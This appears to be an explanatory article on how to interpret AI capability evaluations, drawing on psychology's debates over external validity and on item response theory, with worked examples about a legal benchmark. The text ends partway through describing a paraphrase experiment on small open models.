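# Generalising from AI capability evaluations: tests of theories and estimates for user populations

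## What does an AI evaluation result say before anyone generalises from it?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Evaluators give the system tasks, record its outputs and score them by a rule. Developers run these tests to compare models and to decide whether a model is safe to release. Governments and companies use them before regulating or adopting a system. Most systems tested today are built on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and operate other software.

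An evaluation result is the recorded performance of a particular system on particular tasks, under stated conditions and scoring rules. Most people want to know about tasks and users the evaluation didn't cover, so they generalise from the result in one of two ways. Some use it to test a theory about what the system can do and why, while others use it to estimate how often something will happen in a defined population of users and tasks. Methodologists in psychology and consumer research drew this distinction long before language models existed.

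Common rules for AI testing are recent. Early in 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft guide. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge. Later that year, nine countries and the European Union issued joint guidance for independent evaluators. That guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), covers how to choose and run automated tests but leaves interpreting the results out of scope.

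### Three kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators can give to one model after another. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the model picks from a list and a program checks the choice against a key. In an open-ended benchmark, the model writes freely and a grader, often another language model, marks the text against a rubric. Benchmarks are easy to repeat at scale, which is partly why they have become central to comparing models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that choosing to automate scoring tends to make evaluators measure what a machine can mark instead of what they wanted to know about.

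Agent tests use longer tasks. The system gets a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through many steps before anyone scores the outcome. A typical task is to repair a faulty program, and the score depends on whether the program then runs. Evaluators must also supply scaffolding, the software that lets the model call its tools and keep track of its work, and a sandbox, a sealed computing environment in which it can act. A failure can therefore come from the model, the scaffolding or a badly configured sandbox. Agents can also be unreliable, succeeding on one attempt and failing on the next.

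Human uplift studies compare how well people perform with and without an AI system, usually by assigning them at random to one condition or the other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, objects to the word "uplift" because it presupposes an improvement, when access to AI may leave performance unchanged or make it worse. Organisations also disagree about the word's scope. The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance, while the UK AI Safety Institute has used it for help that a system might give to people with harmful aims.

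### What one percentage depends on

In a hypothetical benchmark, a model answers 160 of 200 legal questions correctly, a score of 80%. That score may change if any of the following changes.

An evaluation result describes a particular version of a model, run with particular settings. A product name can cover several versions, and a provider may update the model behind an online service without telling its users. The settings include how much randomness the model uses when it picks its words.

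The result also depends on the harness, the software around the model during the test, which includes prompts, tools, memory handling and limits on time or spending. A test in which the model can search a database of case law is different from one in which it must answer from memory. Evaluators differ too in elicitation, the effort they make to bring out a system's best performance. Too little effort understates what the model can do, while too much on the same items can overstate it. If the evaluators rewrote the prompt thirty times and kept the version with the highest score, part of the 80% reflects how well the prompt fits those 200 questions.

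The choice of questions probably affects the score more than anything else. Sampling principles favour a random draw from a list of all relevant questions, but benchmarks rarely use one. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 7.0% of the articles it covered relied on random sampling alone. Another 27.0% took at least some questions because they were convenient to get, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The questions may also have been in the model's training data, which evaluators call contamination. If so, the model could be recalling a correct answer rather than working it out.

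Grading errors can distort a score even when the questions look clear-cut. Suppose an automated grader passes every right answer but also a quarter of the wrong ones. A reported score of 160 out of 200 would then correspond to about 147 right answers, or 73%. Evaluators can detect such errors by checking a representative sample of the grader's marks against human judgement.

Finally, an evaluation result is specific to the date of the test. Courts and legislatures change the law, so an answer that was right in March may be wrong in October. Once the questions circulate online, later models can train on them.

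Even with all of this held still, one percentage can stand for two quantities. In an account of its statistical work on benchmarks, NIST's *New Report* (2026), the agency separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these exact questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of questions like them. The difference shows up in the uncertainty. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy is 80% with no sampling error at all, because the evaluators asked every question on the list. For generalised accuracy the 200 questions are a sample, and the usual calculation gives

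$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200}} \approx 0.80 \pm 0.055,$$

or roughly 74% to 86%. That interval depends on treating the questions as random draws from the wider universe. It makes no allowance for a lopsided choice of items.

An average also doesn't show how consistent the model is. A model that averages 80% on 200 questions could answer 160 correctly every time and miss the other 40 every time, or it could get each question right on four attempts out of five. NIST found a difference of this kind between two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Across repeated attempts at the same question, the models were more consistent on word problems about simple tables than on problems about logical validity, but their performance varied less between questions on the validity problems.

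Strictly, the invented result is that on a given day, one version of one model answered these 200 questions with these prompts and tools, and this grader accepted 160 of the answers.

### Adding people to the test

Now suppose researchers recruit 100 lawyers and randomly assign half to work with the model. The other half use their ordinary legal database. The lawyers with the model answer 72% of a set of questions correctly and the others 60%, a difference of 12 percentage points. These numbers are invented too.

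The difference depends on everything in the previous list, and also on the participants, their training and the control condition. Lawyers who volunteer for an AI study may be keener on the technology, and more practised with it, than their colleagues. If the researchers gave the model group an hour's lesson in legal research along with the software, the lesson may account for some of the 12 points. Comparing the model with a good legal database is a harder test than comparing it with no help at all. The difference also shrinks if control participants secretly use a chatbot on their phones, and grows if they lose heart because they missed out on the tool.

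Researchers guard against some of this confusion by naming an estimand before they collect data. An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, with its population, outcome and comparison stated. The trial above has at least two possible estimands. The 12 points are the effect of offering lawyers the model, whether or not they use it, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect. Another estimand is the average effect among lawyers who would use the model if offered it. Suppose only 60% of the lawyers with access ever opened the model, no one in the control group did, and the offer by itself made no difference to anyone. Then this second effect is 12 divided by 0.6, or 20 points. A managing partner deciding whether to buy licences for the whole firm needs the 12-point figure, and will expect too much if a report gives only the 20 without explaining whom it covers.

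The partner's firm is a target population, meaning the users, tasks, systems and settings that a claim is about, whether or not the study sampled them. The 100 lawyers may or may not resemble it. A difference between them matters if it is a moderator, a feature of users, tasks or settings that changes the size or direction of an effect. Years of experience could be one, if the model helps trainees a lot and senior lawyers hardly at all. Finding such a pattern does not prove that experience is the cause. *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, from the research network Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP), points out that a trait researchers only observe may be correlated with the actual cause. Trainees might gain more because they have used chatbots more. Researchers cannot randomly assign years of experience, but they can randomly assign practice with the tool and see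 whether it changes the effect.

### Four kinds of validity

Methodologists sort the ways a conclusion can be wrong into four types. Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity in 1957, and he and Thomas Cook added statistical conclusion validity and construct validity in 1979.

- Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is said to measure; a legal test that rewards recall of case names has little of it as a measure of legal reasoning.
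- Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the treatment caused the difference it found; control lawyers who secretly use the model weaken it.
- External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for people, systems, outcomes and settings other than those studied; a gain among law students may vanish among judges.
- Statistical conclusion validity is the degree to which the numbers justify the conclusion drawn from them; a trial with ten lawyers in each group can easily miss a real effect or exaggerate one.

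Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. Even a flawless randomised trial of how fast lawyers write does not measure whether their advice improved. The terms also matter for regulation, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) point out in *External Validity*, a review of the social-science literature, that validity belongs to the inferences people draw from a study, and that the same design can support one inference but not another. The invented 80% therefore can't be judged valid or invalid until someone draws an inference from it. This is easy to forget when people talk about a "valid benchmark".

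### Four ways to extend a finding

External validity has to be broken down further, because a finding can fail to generalise for unrelated reasons. A 1982 scheme by Lee Cronbach and Karen Shapiro lists units, treatments, outcomes and settings. The units in a social experiment are usually people, but a benchmark has no participants, so its questions serve as the units.

| Dimension | What it means for AI | A change to the legal example |
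|---|---|---|
| People | Users and tasks | Senior tax lawyers for trainees; clients' queries for exam questions |
| Treatments | Model and harness | The next model version, or the same one with a case-law database |
| Outcomes | Measures | Whether a client could safely act on the advice, instead of a match with an answer key |
| Contexts | Setting and date | A busy office in another country, two years later |

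Findley and colleagues count time as a separate dimension, and there is a case for doing so with AI, because the model, its users' habits and the law can all change between a study and its publication. They also add mechanisms, the causal processes that must operate in the new case for the finding to hold there. They warn that a finding may hold when the measure changes and hold when the date changes, yet fail when both change at once, and this applies directly to AI tests. For example, separate evidence that the legal score holds up on a newer model and that it holds up in another country would not show how the newer model does in that country.

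The same review distinguishes generalisability from transportability, which people often confuse. Generalisability concerns inference from a sample to the population it was drawn from, such as from 200 questions to the question bank that contains them. Transportability concerns inference to a different population, such as the queries a particular law firm receives. The second kind of inference is usually harder, and it is the kind buyers and regulators mostly need.

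### Two claims from the legal score

Someone who reads that the model scored 80% might conclude that it can reason about law. That is a claim about a capability, a lasting property that nobody observes directly but that is supposed to explain a system's performance across many tasks, including tasks not yet tried. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) separates tests that report performance on a set of items from tests designed to infer the hidden factors behind that performance. He argues that a success rate is often of little value unless we know how demanding the items were. He also asks what it would mean for a chess program to beat the world champion and lose to an amateur. Anyone who called that program "good at chess" would have to explain why it lost to the amateur.

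Another reader might conclude that "lawyers at firms of this kind will get correct answers this often". This claim is about a quantity in a target population. It could be true even if the model has no general grasp of law, as long as the firms' questions resemble the ones it gets right.

The 80% score doesn't establish either claim by itself, because it depends on the test's mix of questions. Suppose the model answers 90% of routine questions and 40% of hard ones correctly. On a test with 160 routine questions and 40 hard ones, it gets 144 plus 16 right, which is 160 out of 200, or 80%. With the mix reversed, the same model gets 36 plus 64 right, or 50%, though its capability hasn't changed. Burden requires a reported capability to stay the same when the distribution of difficulty changes, and a raw percentage does not. Evaluators also can't simply trust labels that mark questions as hard.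 When NIST analysed 22 models on a benchmark of science questions, the difficulty that the question writers assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty the models had.

The 80% score has several possible explanations. The model may be reasoning, applying legal rules to new facts. It may also have memorised the questions, faced an easy set, or benefited from a lenient grader. All of these predict the same score on this test, so we cannot tell from the score which is correct.

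The claim about lawyers fails at an earlier point. No lawyer took part in the benchmark, and the firms' questions may have the second mix of difficulty, where the model alone would get 50%. A lawyer using the model may also describe the problem badly, reject good advice or accept bad advice, and the 80% score doesn't measure how often that happens.

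## How does testing a theory differ from estimating an effect for a population?

The two claims someone might draw from the legal score match a distinction from consumer research, made by Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1981) in *Designing Research for Application*. In effects application, the researcher expects the effect found in the study to occur among other people too. In theory application, the researcher uses the study to test a general explanation, then applies that explanation to the new case. Calder and his co-authors thought the two rest on different philosophical assumptions and call for different methods. They blamed much of the confusion over whether students and laboratories are good enough for research on a failure to distinguish the two kinds of application.

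### What each purpose demands of a study

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to know how much more soup it would sell if it put up signs limiting each shopper to twelve tins. It could pick stores at random, put the signs up in half of them and count the tins each store sells in a month. For this estimate, the participants have to be the chain's own customers, or people who resemble them in whatever affects soup buying. The setting has to be an ordinary shop, and the sign has to be the one the chain would use. The measure has to be sales, because people who say they would buy six tins may buy two.

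Suppose a psychologist has a theory about why such a sign might work. The theory is that people choosing a quantity start from whatever number is in front of them and don't adjust it enough, a tendency called anchoring. If so, even an irrelevant number should affect them. To test this, the psychologist brings 80 students into a laboratory, gives half of them a seat ticket numbered 12 and the other half a ticket numbered 3, and asks each how many tins of soup they would buy. The theory covers anyone choosing a quantity, so the experiment can test it even though supermarkets don't hand out seat tickets. If the students with the higher number choose no more tins than the others, that is evidence against the theory.

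Students suit this test because the theory applies to them as much as to anyone. They are also fairly alike in age, income and cooking habits, so there is less variation to hide the effect, and a defender of the theory will find it harder to blame a failure on noise. A quiet laboratory helps for the same reason. The psychologist should vary the measures, though, perhaps by asking about hours of parking as well as tins of soup, because an effect that appeared only with soup might come from something peculiar to soup.

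The same students are no use to the managers, because their choices are a poor guide to what parents and pensioners buy. Students would also be the wrong participants for some theories, such as one about how parents shop for their children.

Even if the anchoring theory passes its test, the managers won't know how much the sign would change sales in their shops. They might use the theory to design a better sign, perhaps with a larger number on it, but they would still have to try that sign in their shops. Some customers may resent rationing and buy less, an effect the theory doesn't cover.

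### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

The best-known defence of laboratory work along these lines is Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). Critics of laboratory psychology complained that its findings would not generalise because its participants were unusual and its settings artificial. Mook answered that experimenters often don't intend to generalise the finding. Some want to show that a thing can happen, even if it rarely does. Others want to test a theory's prediction about what will happen in the laboratory. He added that an artificial setting sometimes makes a result more impressive, as when an effect appears under conditions that should have prevented it.

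One of Mook's examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant rhesus monkeys in the 1950s. Many psychologists then believed that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers relieve hunger. Harlow separated infant monkeys from their mothers and gave them two substitute figures, one made of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. If the hunger theory were right, infants that got their milk from the wire figure should have become attached to it. They fed from it but spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one.

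Data from Harlow's monkeys couldn't be used to estimate how many hours a day wild infants spend clinging to their mothers. The monkeys were born in captivity, Harlow hadn't chosen them to represent even captive monkeys, and monkeys in the wild never meet a wire mother. But Harlow was testing the hunger theory, which was about infants in general, including these ones, and its prediction for them was wrong.

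Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, argued that evidence can be less useful because it resembles what it is meant to explain. Suppose a road is wet, and one person thinks it rained while another thinks someone washed it. Wet streets in the next town resemble the wet road, but someone could have washed them too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are much stronger evidence of rain, even though they look nothing like a road, because washing the road probably wouldn't wet them.

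Chow's scientific example is a 1969 experiment on memory by Sternberg, who asked people to memorise one, two or four digits. He then showed them a single digit and timed how long they took to decide whether it was in the set. Sternberg considered three accounts of how people search their memory:

- If they check all the digits at once, the size of the set should make no difference to their speed.
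- If they check one digit at a time and stop when they find a match, a set of $n$ digits takes $n$ comparisons when the digit is absent, but only $(n+1)/2$ on average when it is present. Each extra digit should then slow "yes" answers half as much as "no" answers.
- If they check one at a time but always go through the whole set, each extra digit should slow both answers equally.

Sternberg's participants showed the last of the three patterns. Hardly anyone needs to do this task in daily life, but a more lifelike task would have added reading and distraction, which would have made the patterns harder to tell apart.

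Chow contrasts such experiments with a fertiliser trial, in which researchers test the same product that farmers will spread on their fields. Farmers will act on the yield, so it matters a great deal whether the trial plot resembles their land. By contrast, Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982) wrote in *External validity is more than skin deep* that psychologists don't conduct experiments to establish population estimates, and that a realistic setting may help with such estimates but isn't necessary for testing a causal hypothesis.

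Mook's defence applies to fewer experiments than this suggests, because many researchers want to draw conclusions about the world outside the laboratory. The commentary *Unjustified generalization* describes many experiments in social psychology as existence proofs, which show that X can cause Y under tightly controlled conditions. They can't show how much X contributes to a real-world problem, although researchers often cite that problem to explain why their experiment matters. The commentary's example is stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. The effect appears to be smaller in studies that more closely resemble real high-stakes testing. A laboratory demonstration of stereotype threat could therefore be sound even if the effect explains very little of the gap between groups in an actual exam.

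### Lynch's objection about background factors

In *On the External Validity of Experiments in Consumer Research* (1982), John Lynch disagreed with Calder and his co-authors. Every experiment has background factors that the experimenter doesn't manipulate, such as the participants' age or their experience with a product. If one of these turns out to be a moderator and the theory doesn't allow for it, the theory is wrong or incomplete. Lynch concluded that people who test theories must consider external validity themselves.

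In the seat-ticket example, suppose anchoring works on people who have no idea how much soup they need, but not on people who have bought it every week for years. The higher number would add two tins among novices and none among experienced shoppers. Most students are novices, so the psychologist would find a difference of nearly two tins and count it as a success for a theory about everyone. A colleague who tested only experienced shoppers would find no difference and reject the theory. Neither would discover that experience matters. A sample split evenly between the two groups would reveal this only if the psychologist compared them, because the overall average would be one tin, which isn't the effect in either group.

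The same doubt applies to Harlow's result. The infants may have preferred cloth partly because losing their mothers left them craving contact.

Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, replied that the way theoretical research progresses is a reason not to maximise external validity in any single study. This is easy to defend on practical grounds, because possible background factors are endless and a sample that varied on all of them would be so noisy that a theory could hardly fail the test. Researchers do better to run a series of studies, each testing a particular rival explanation. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983), in *Beyond External Validity*, still ranked external validity below other kinds of validity when the aim is to test a theory. But they also proposed an approach that would treat it as equal to construct validity in such tests, which seems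 to concede part of Lynch's point.

The sociologist Jeffrey Lucas argued in *Theory-Testing, Generalization, and the Problem of External Validity* (2003) that no research procedure can produce external validity on its own. He said researchers testing a theory should ask whether their measures reflect its concepts and whether their setting lies within its scope, the conditions under which it is supposed to hold. By that standard, the psychologist with the seat tickets made a mistake before choosing any students, by never saying whether the theory covered experienced shoppers.

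Lynch is right that a theory about everyone gets little support from people who are all alike in some way that could matter. Purposive variation means deliberately including different people, outcomes or settings to see whether a finding still holds. It usually solves this problem better than a representative sample, which may include too few people who differ in the relevant way to show a difference in results. Chow suggests doubting that a theory applies to a new situation only when there is a theoretical reason to, and then deriving a new prediction for that situation and testing it. That keeps the work manageable, but researchers who follow his advice will miss any factor that nobody has thought of.

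### Does a theory test avoid induction?

The psychologists Tal Yarkoni and Daniel Lakens disagreed about whether testing a theory requires induction, which is reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. In his preprint *The Generalizability Crisis*, Yarkoni had argued that psychologists make verbal claims far broader than their statistics can support. One of his examples was the claim that cleanliness makes people's moral judgements less severe. The evidence for such a claim might be that certain people rated certain stories less harshly after reading certain words.

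Lakens, who reviewed the preprint for a journal, objected that this reverses the order of events. The researchers had started with their claim, deduced a prediction from it and found that the prediction came true, rather than inferring the claim from the data. He appealed to the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that confirming instances could show a theory to be true or even probable. In Lakens's view, the goal of repeating a finding with new people and procedures is to test the claim more severely.

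Yarkoni, in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, replied that this kind of deduction doesn't work. If a theory implies a result and the result doesn't occur, it is valid to conclude that the theory is false. In practice this is rarely so simple, because the prediction also depends on background assumptions that could be wrong. But psychologists mostly argue that a theory is right because it implies a result and the result occurred. That is invalid, since something else may have produced the result. The argument would work if the result could occur only when the theory was true, but in psychology this is almost never the case.

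Yarkoni thinks a weaker version is reasonable. If a result would be unlikely unless the theory were true, and the result occurs, then the theory is probably true. But a researcher then has to defend the claim that the result would otherwise be unlikely. The result usually comes from inferential statistics, so the deductive argument depends on an inductive step from a sample to a population. The researcher therefore has to ask whether that population is the one the theory is about.

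An invented calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose many people each judge four stories, and those who first read words about cleanliness are more lenient by 0.2 points on average. The effect may differ between people, with variance $\sigma^2$, and between stories, with variance $\tau^2$. With $n$ people and $k$ stories, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{k}}.$$

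Suppose there are enough people for the first term alone to give a standard error of 0.05. An analysis that ignores the differences between stories then puts the effect four standard errors from zero. But if the effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.4, the second term alone gives $0.4/\sqrt{4} = 0.2$. The combined standard error is about 0.21, which puts the effect about one standard error from zero. The first analysis can support a claim about these four stories, but not one about moral judgement in general. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because that shrinks only the first term.

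The two also disagreed about how severe psychological tests can be. Yarkoni's model of a severe test was Einstein's 1907 prediction that gravity would redden light. The prediction made no sense at the time except under Einstein's own theory, so confirming it decades later strongly supported that theory. Lakens thought psychologists could also make risky predictions, such as that an effect will appear only under specific conditions. Yarkoni accepted this in principle but thought researchers overrate such tests. If a theory makes six independent predictions about direction, the chance of getting all six right by luck is 1 in 64. But participants often guess what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. If that made each prediction 90% likely to come true, all six would come true 53% of the time ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$), whether or not the theory was correct.

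Yarkoni says he repeatedly asked Lakens for an example of a severe test in psychology and received only one. In that experiment, Vohs and colleagues wanted to show that ego depletion, the supposed weakening of self-control after use, is more than tiredness. People who had suppressed their emotions during disgusting films later chose to blast an opponent with louder noise, whereas people who had gone without sleep did not. Yarkoni points out that the same pattern could arise if both treatments affected the same thing and the researchers measured one of them less accurately.

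Yarkoni's argument about logic is stronger, though Lakens can accept most of it. He can still hold that studies exist to test theories and that variety makes a test harder to pass. But he can't excuse researchers from saying which people and materials their results cover. How far they need to generalise depends on the test's result. To refute a theory about all infant monkeys, Harlow needed only a reliable result for monkeys like his, assuming the separation hadn't distorted it. Supporting a theory about all infants would take much more evidence.

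### Generalising an effect needs theory too

The history of scurvy, recounted in *Distinguishing Constructs from Variables in Designing Research* (Calder, Brendl and colleagues, 2021), suggests that people need theory even when they only want to carry an effect to a new place. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave different remedies to different sailors and found that lemons and oranges relieved the disease. He concluded that citrus fruit prevents scurvy and recommended a syrup of boiled fruit. The British Navy used West Indian limes because they were cheaper, and boiled them so that they would keep, but the limes didn't work.

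Lind's result was sound, but nobody knew which features of the fruit mattered. Casimir Funk proposed the idea of vitamins in 1912, and around 1930 Albert Szent-Györgyi identified ascorbic acid as vitamin C. This explained the failure of West Indian limes, which contained little of the vitamin and lost much of that when boiled. It also explained why kale prevents scurvy and why sailors could protect themselves by eating the ship's rats.

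Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) make the general argument in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*. They imagine a research team working with a court in Riverside County, California, where many people ignore jury summonses. The team randomly sends some of them a plain reminder postcard and others one that threatens fines or imprisonment. Turnout is 10% higher with the threat, so the team announces that enforcement messages cause juror turnout. It then repeats the experiment in Orange County, which is richer, finds no effect, and decides that affluence must suppress it.

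Such a claim has the form "α causes β in γ", where α is the cause, β the outcome and γ the conditions, and it can be wrong about any of the three. Perhaps the threatening postcard worked because its text was longer rather than because of the threat. Perhaps the court recorded people with an approved excuse as having turned up. The two counties also differ in many ways besides affluence. Randomisation shows that something about one postcard changed something in the court's records. Researchers must make assumptions about construct and external validity to say what the cause was, what it changed and where it will work again. Esterling and his co-authors argue that these assumptions come from theory and knowledge of the subject, and that without them the general causal claim doesn't follow from the experiment.

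Researchers depend least on theory when they take a random sample from the population they care about and test exactly the treatment that population will receive. The soup chain could come close to this. Once the population or the treatment changes, someone has to judge which differences matter. Statisticians can reweight a sample to match a new population in age or income, but first they need a reason to think age and income are the right things to match.

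Even so, testing a theory and estimating an effect are separate tasks, because a result can discredit a theory but not an estimate, or the reverse. If the soup signs raise sales by 3% when the managers expected 8%, their estimate was wrong, but the anchoring theory may still be right. If seat tickets don't influence students at all, that is evidence against the theory, but it doesn't change a sales figure from the chain's own shops. The tasks also often call for different samples, since a theory test often benefits from participants who are alike, while an estimate needs participants who resemble the population. But people can't do either task in isolation, because those who test theories have to say which population their statistics describe, and those who apply an effect to a new population need a theory of what might change it.

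### How well laboratory effects match field effects

Whether laboratory effects carry over to ordinary life is partly an empirical question. In 1999 Craig Anderson and colleagues compared 38 pairs of average effects, each with one from laboratory studies and one from field studies of the same topic, and found a correlation of .73. Researchers often cited this as evidence that a new laboratory finding would probably generalise. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) repeated the comparison with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies.

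Mitchell found nearly the same overall correlation, .71, after he removed one extreme pair (it was .64 with that pair included). But a correlation mainly shows whether effects that are large in the laboratory also tend to be large in the field, not whether their sizes match. The average effect, measured as a correlation, was .17 in both settings, and the average difference between the two was .01, but these differences had a standard deviation of .18. For a single topic, the gap between laboratory and field could therefore easily be as large as the average effect.

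The overall figure also hid large differences between branches of psychology. Industrial-organisational psychology, the study of people at work, did far better than social psychology:

| | Pairs correlated | Correlation between laboratory and field | Effects that changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 216 | .71 | 30 of 215 (14%) |
| Industrial-organisational psychology | 72 | .89 | 2 of 71 (3%) |
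| Social psychology | 80 | .53 | 21 of 80 (26%) |

Without the studies of people at work, the overall correlation fell to .55. A change of sign means that an effect was positive in the laboratory and negative in the field, or the reverse. In one pair from the 1999 comparison, ingratiation raised the evaluations people received by 0.38 standard deviations in university studies but lowered them very slightly in the field, so a manager who acted on the laboratory result would have done a little harm.

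About 23% of small laboratory effects changed sign in the field, compared with 6% of medium effects and 3% of large ones. Social psychologists study many small effects, which partly explains why their results carried over less well. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggested another reason, that psychologists who study work often try to recreate the workplace in the laboratory, whereas social psychologists more often try to produce the same thoughts or feelings with different materials. He didn't test this explanation. The pattern also had exceptions, such as leadership studies, which carried over better when social psychologists had done the meta-analysis.

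These figures probably overstate how closely a new laboratory finding would match results in the field. Each compares averages over many studies, which smooth out the oddities of any single experiment, and researchers tend to write meta-analyses about topics where earlier experiments succeeded. In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2014) found a rank correlation of 0.73 between lab and field results from social-science experiments that researchers had run in parallel in both settings. They warned that the haphazard way researchers come to make such comparisons may distort this figure.

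How much a reversed sign matters depends on what the experiment was for. In Mook's kind of experiment it may not matter, because the experimenter never predicted what would happen in the field. Mitchell accepts this, but points out that an organisation deciding whether to pay for a programme needs to know the direction and size of the effect where it will use the programme. Even a high correlation across a discipline can't establish either one for a particular programme.

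Anyone who designs an AI evaluation faces the same choice between testing a theory and estimating an effect for a population. Puzzles that no user would pose can refute a theory of how an AI model reasons, or a statistical model that predicts the AI's scores on untried tasks. But a law firm that wants to estimate an effect for its own lawyers needs a study of similar people and questions.

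## When does an evaluation test a theory of capability, and how have such theories fared?

An evaluation can refute a theory of what an AI model can do only if someone has stated the theory, and most people who publish benchmark scores don't state one. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that these people still rely on a theory, because anyone who reads a score as a sign of capability assumes something about how capability produces right answers.

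They contrast language models with a program that detects a rare disease. That program has one clear purpose, so its developers can work out how to score it. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, a program that always reports no disease is right 99% of the time, so accuracy alone is the wrong measure. A general-purpose language model is used for many different tasks. One question in a broad benchmark may require factual recall, an understanding of the wording and several kinds of reasoning, so a higher score could reflect an improvement in any of these.

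### Theories behind a percentage

The simplest theory is classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and concerns tests taken by people. It treats an observed score $\phi$ as the sum of a true score $\theta$ and an error $\varepsilon$:

$$\phi = \theta + \varepsilon.$$

The error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true score. Over many equivalent versions of a test, the errors would cancel out and the average score would approach the true score. Jo and Wilson say that nearly all AI evaluations use this theory, because the evaluations report the average number of right answers and count every question equally. A model that solves ten easy questions and fails ten hard ones gets the same score as a model that does the opposite.

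Item response theory treats those two models differently. It gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$, and says that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

In the simplest version of item response theory, a test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Fuller versions also let questions differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Standardised tests that adapt to the candidate use this theory, and so do many recent methods for shortening AI benchmarks. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills, such as addition and subtraction. They specify which skills each question needs and allow for slips and lucky guesses.

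These theories all treat mistakes as random noise. Jo and Wilson think this is fairly reasonable for people but wrong for AI systems, whose scores shift systematically with the wording of a question, the model's settings and the earlier conversation. They write the score on question $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $s$ is the effect of the wording, $r$ the effect of the settings and $g$ the effect of the context. Evaluators who ask each question in only one wording can't separate $s$ from $\theta$. The errors may not cancel out across questions either, because the same few people usually write the whole benchmark in the same style.

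One reply is that benchmarks are engineering tools, and developers need only a quick way to tell whether a change helped. Jo and Wilson don't object to that use, but they point out that people often reuse the same scores as evidence of scientific progress. Their claim seems too strong for a developer who just wants to know which of two prompts gets more right answers on a fixed list, but it applies once the developer says that the higher-scoring prompt made the model better at reasoning.

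### A prediction that could fail

Some theories rule out so little that an evaluation can barely test them. For example, a model's average of 73% on one set of questions is, by itself, compatible with any score on a harder set. Item response theory is more useful because it relates scores on the two sets.

Suppose evaluators know from testing other models that one batch of questions has difficulty 0 and another has difficulty 2. A new model gets 73% on the easier batch. Its ability must then be about 1, because $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. That is one unit below the difficulty of the harder batch, so the theory predicts a score of $1/(1+e^{1}) \approx 0.27$, or 27%, on that batch.

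With 100 questions in each batch, a score from about 16% to 41% would fit this prediction, because both scores vary by chance. A score of 70% or 5% would count against the theory, because a single ability and a single scale of difficulty wouldn't explain the model's results. If the model scored 70%, it might have seen the harder questions during training, or it might not share the weaknesses that made them hard for earlier models. If it scored 5%, those questions might need a separate skill that it lacks.

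The format of the questions also matters. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing still has a 25% chance of being right. A common extension of the formula allows for this with a guessing rate $c$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

With $c = 0.25$, a score of 73% on the easier batch implies an ability of only about 0.58, and the predicted score on the harder batch rises to about 40%. A result of 50% would count against the formula without guessing but would just about fit the formula with it. Evaluators who choose between the formulas after seeing the result can therefore avoid counting a failed prediction against the theory.

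A mechanism test checks a theory of what produces performance against a prediction that could turn out to be false, so the evaluators need to fix the prediction in advance. They should also vary the supposed cause and keep everything else the same. To test the theory that models fail when a problem takes many steps, they could write pairs of problems on the same topic, of similar length and in similar words, that differ only in the number of steps. They also have to rule out other explanations for a success. New questions make it less likely that the model memorised the answers, and open-ended questions make the answers hard to guess.

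### Asking the same question in other words

Jo and Wilson ran an experiment that comes close to this design, changing the wording of questions while keeping the problems the same. In one task, models had to judge whether an argument was deductively valid. If a model does this by working out the argument's logical form, a paraphrase that preserves the form should not change its answer.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Four of the eight tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which earlier language models did poorly, and included judging causes, spotting sarcasm and checking arguments. The other four were elementary language tasks from LMEntry, such as choosing the longer of two words. Other researchers had already prepared about 150 phrasings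 of each task, which people had checked. For each question, Jo and Wilson used 20 of these phrasings and, where it made sense, also changed the order of the answer options.

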